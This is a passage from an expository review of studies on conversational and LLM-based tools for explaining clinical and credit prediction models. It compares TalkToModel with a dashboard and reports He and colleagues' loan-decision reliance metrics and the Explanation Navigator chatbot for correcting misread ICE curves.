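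A language model can also test a predictive model directly, without using the curves. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) reports a blinded test with 24 models, each with a planted flaw, such as a reversed effect. The language model sent cases to each model, studied the predictions and found the flaw in 96 per cent of 72 runs. Its descriptions were also more faithful to the models than an additive approximation fitted by an analyst, although about three times as long.

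This is strong evidence that language models can investigate a predictive model competently, but the test was easier than a real audit. The flaws were large, and the language model knew which three kinds to look for. All the predictive models came from one dataset. When the language model proposed unexpected relationships as facts about patients, only about one in nine held up in later patients.

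### Looking up facts about a model

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard in a study with 45 health workers and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each participant used each tool to answer five questions about a diabetes model. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction. Participants could answer that they couldn't tell.

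| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers: correct when answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: correct when answered | 62.5% | 100% |

With unanswered questions counted as wrong, the health workers' score rose from 49 to 79 per cent and the professionals' from 46 to 94 per cent. The median time per question fell from 159 to 76 seconds.

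The improvement is large, but part of it is due to the dashboard's design. Nearly half of the errors with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for a single prediction. To answer them, users had to open the right tab, select the case and sort the features. A simpler dashboard might have prevented many of these errors. Only 54 per cent of the professionals thought they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard, compared with 73 per cent of the health workers. One professional wrote, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself".

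Barbu and colleagues gave five people with healthcare backgrounds the same explanations of a heart disease model in a chat and in a dashboard, and neither was clearly better. Participants found the chat easier to start with, while the dashboard let them see global and local information together. All three interviewees wanted a tool that combined the two. With only five participants, the study is more useful for these comments than for its scores.

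### Ten loan decisions

He and colleagues tested a harder task, deciding when to follow a model's advice. They gave 306 people ten loan applications each. Participants first decided alone whether each applicant was creditworthy, then saw the model's recommendation and could change their answer. The model was right about seven of the ten applicants.

There were five groups of 61 or 62 people:

- One group saw the recommendation without an explanation.
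- One had a dashboard with five explanations: PD plots, SHAP, a counterfactual, a what-if editor and the path through a decision tree.
- One got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot by clicking on prepared questions. To see a PD plot, for example, they asked how a feature influences creditworthiness in general and chose the feature from a list.
- One used a similar chatbot that also compared the explanations with the three features the participant had named as most important.
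- One could type questions to an agent based on GPT-4, which chose among the explanations and described the results.

The study measured reliance in four ways:

agreement = final answers that match the advice / all answers

switching = changes to the model's answer / cases of initial disagreement

RAIR = changes to the model's answer when it was right / cases where the person was initially wrong and the model right

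RSR = correct answers kept / cases where the person was initially right and the model wrong

RAIR stands for "relative positive AI reliance" and RSR for "relative positive self-reliance". A person who always knows when to follow the model scores 1 on both.

Take someone who is initially right about six of the ten applicants and disagrees with the model about five. The model is right about three of those five and wrong about two. The measures then depend on which answers the person changes:

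| Answers changed | Agreement | Switching | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| All five | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Two for the better, one for the worse | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Three for the better | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The last two rows have the same agreement and switching, but one person ends up with 70 per cent correct and the other with 90, so the study also needed the two ratios.

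The actual averages were:

| Group | Accuracy | Agreement | Switching | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Scripted chatbot | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Chatbot with the user's criteria | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Language-model agent | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

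People with explanations switched to the model's answer almost twice as often as people without them. Some of these switches corrected mistakes, since RAIR was higher in all four groups. That increase was statistically significant only for the scripted chatbot, and not at the stricter level the researchers had set. But people also gave up correct answers more often, and RSR fell from 0.57 to 0.29 with the dashboard and to 0.11 with the agent. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the 0.70 it would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

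RSR is a rough measure here because the model made only three mistakes, so each participant had at most three chances to reject bad advice. Participants who made the same three mistakes unaided had no chances, so the averages depend partly on how the researchers counted them.

### Did the conversations improve understanding?

In He and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of their understanding did not differ significantly between the conversational interfaces and the dashboard. This result did not support the hypothesis that conversation improves understanding more than a dashboard does, although the paper's abstract says that it can. People with explanations found the model more understandable and predictable than people without them, but the chatbots had no significant advantage over the dashboard on these measures either.

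The study measured objective understanding by comparing the three features each participant considered most important with SHAP's ranking. The agent's users did significantly worse than the other three groups that received explanations. This is surprising, because they had opened SHAP more often than the users of the two chatbots.

The study can't isolate the effect of PD plots, because all four groups with explanations had access to all five kinds. The objective measure can't isolate it either, because it scores participants on their agreement with SHAP. A participant could learn from a PD plot how predictions change with income and get no credit for it if SHAP ranked income low for that applicant.

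How often people looked at PD plots also varied with the interface. Each person viewed them an average of 13.5 times with the scripted chatbot and 14.1 times with the version that used their criteria, but only 3.6 times with the agent. He and colleagues suspect that the chatbots' fixed order of options steered people towards certain explanations. The agent showed its suggested questions in random order and also let users type their own.

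### Why people gave up correct answers

He et al. attribute the over-reliance to an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do. On this account, the explanations and the agent's fluent replies made participants feel that they understood the model, so they trusted it too much. The evidence is correlational. Participants who found the explanations more useful agreed with the model more often (0.36) and kept fewer correct answers (−0.30).

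The correlations also fit other accounts. Someone who has just accepted a recommendation may rate its explanation more favourably, and people who were more trusting to begin with gave higher ratings and relied more on the model. Participants whose choice of important features matched SHAP's ranking, a sign of real knowledge about the model, also agreed with the model more (0.47) and kept fewer correct answers (−0.30). An illusion of understanding can't easily explain that result. The researchers could have tested for this illusion directly by asking people to rate their understanding, predict the model's output, and then rate their understanding again.

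A simpler explanation is that most of the displays gave reasons for the model's answer. SHAP and the decision path show how the model reached its recommendation, whether or not that recommendation is right. The model's confidence was high for two of the three wrong recommendations, so the reasons probably looked convincing.

Effort may have mattered too. Participants with the agent took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard and 22 without explanations. The fee was based on an expected 30 minutes, and the bonus for a correct decision was five pence. Some people may have accepted the advice just to finish.

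The agent's especially low RSR may also have other causes. Some users asked the agent whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy, and a reply that supported the model could have seemed like a second, independent judgement. The researchers also recruited the agent group later, as a follow-up, instead of randomly assigning people to it with the other groups. The evidence for a difference between the dashboard and no explanation is stronger, and it shows that explanations can increase over-reliance even without conversation.

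However, following the model was often sensible, because its advice was right 70 per cent of the time, while people working alone in a pilot study were right about 60 per cent of the time. Participants with explanations still rejected about half of the recommendations that would have corrected a mistake. They needed a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and understanding the model is not enough for that, as with the court decisions in the experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan. In the TalkToModel study, by contrast, the questions were about the model itself, so the system could answer them.

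He et al. hoped the chatbot that used participants' own criteria would make people more critical by having them compare those criteria with the model's. But trust and appropriate reliance did not differ significantly from those with the ordinary scripted chatbot.

### Correcting a misread ICE curve

A remedy with better evidence addresses the narrower problem of people seeing things in an ICE curve that it doesn't show. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored credit applications. All nine could tell from an applicant's curves whether raising a feature would raise the score. But they all also used the size or shape of the curves to judge which features had mattered most for the current score, and assumed the same trends applied to other applicants.

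Both inferences fail for the floor feature in the rent model. Flat D has a steep curve but a small SHAP value, and flat C's curve slopes the other way. Whether the first inference fails depends partly on definition, though, because a steep curve does show that a feature could change the prediction a lot.

Showing SHAP and a counterfactual next to the ICE curves did not reliably correct these mistakes. One participant ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that SHAP gave a similar ranking, and took this as proof that the method was valid. A chatbot that answered questions with a more suitable explanation did not solve the problem either, because it never told people what was wrong with their first inference.

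Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and shows one that can. For example, if a user viewing an ICE curve asks which feature is most important, the chatbot explains that the curve varies one feature while the others stay fixed, so it doesn't measure each feature's contribution to the current score. The chatbot then shows an explanation that does. It takes its information about each method's limits from notes the researchers wrote, and ordinary programs calculate the plots.

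They tested the chatbot with 316 people, half of whom worked with ICE curves and half with SHAP. After a practice phase, participants answered ten questions without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The results for ICE were:

| Practice phase | All questions correct | Recognized that the plot could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plot with a short description | 40.1% | 16.4% |
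| Chatbot that only explains the limits | 49.2% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also shows a suitable explanation | 72.0% | 60.6% |

Greater caution does not fully explain why users of the full chatbot scored higher. Caution alone could have raised overall scores, because someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60 per cent, but these users also improved by 13.4 percentage points on the questions that the plot could answer.

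The chatbot had some advantages in this test. The researchers had written its notes with the mistakes from the interviews in mind, and the test covered many of the same mistakes. Chatbot users also had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants, and they spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people who saw only the plot. No group received the same corrections as a printed list, which would be cheaper and might work as well. Participants never had to decide whether to accept the model's score, so the study doesn't show whether reading the curves correctly would have helped them reject bad advice, as participants in the loan study had to do.
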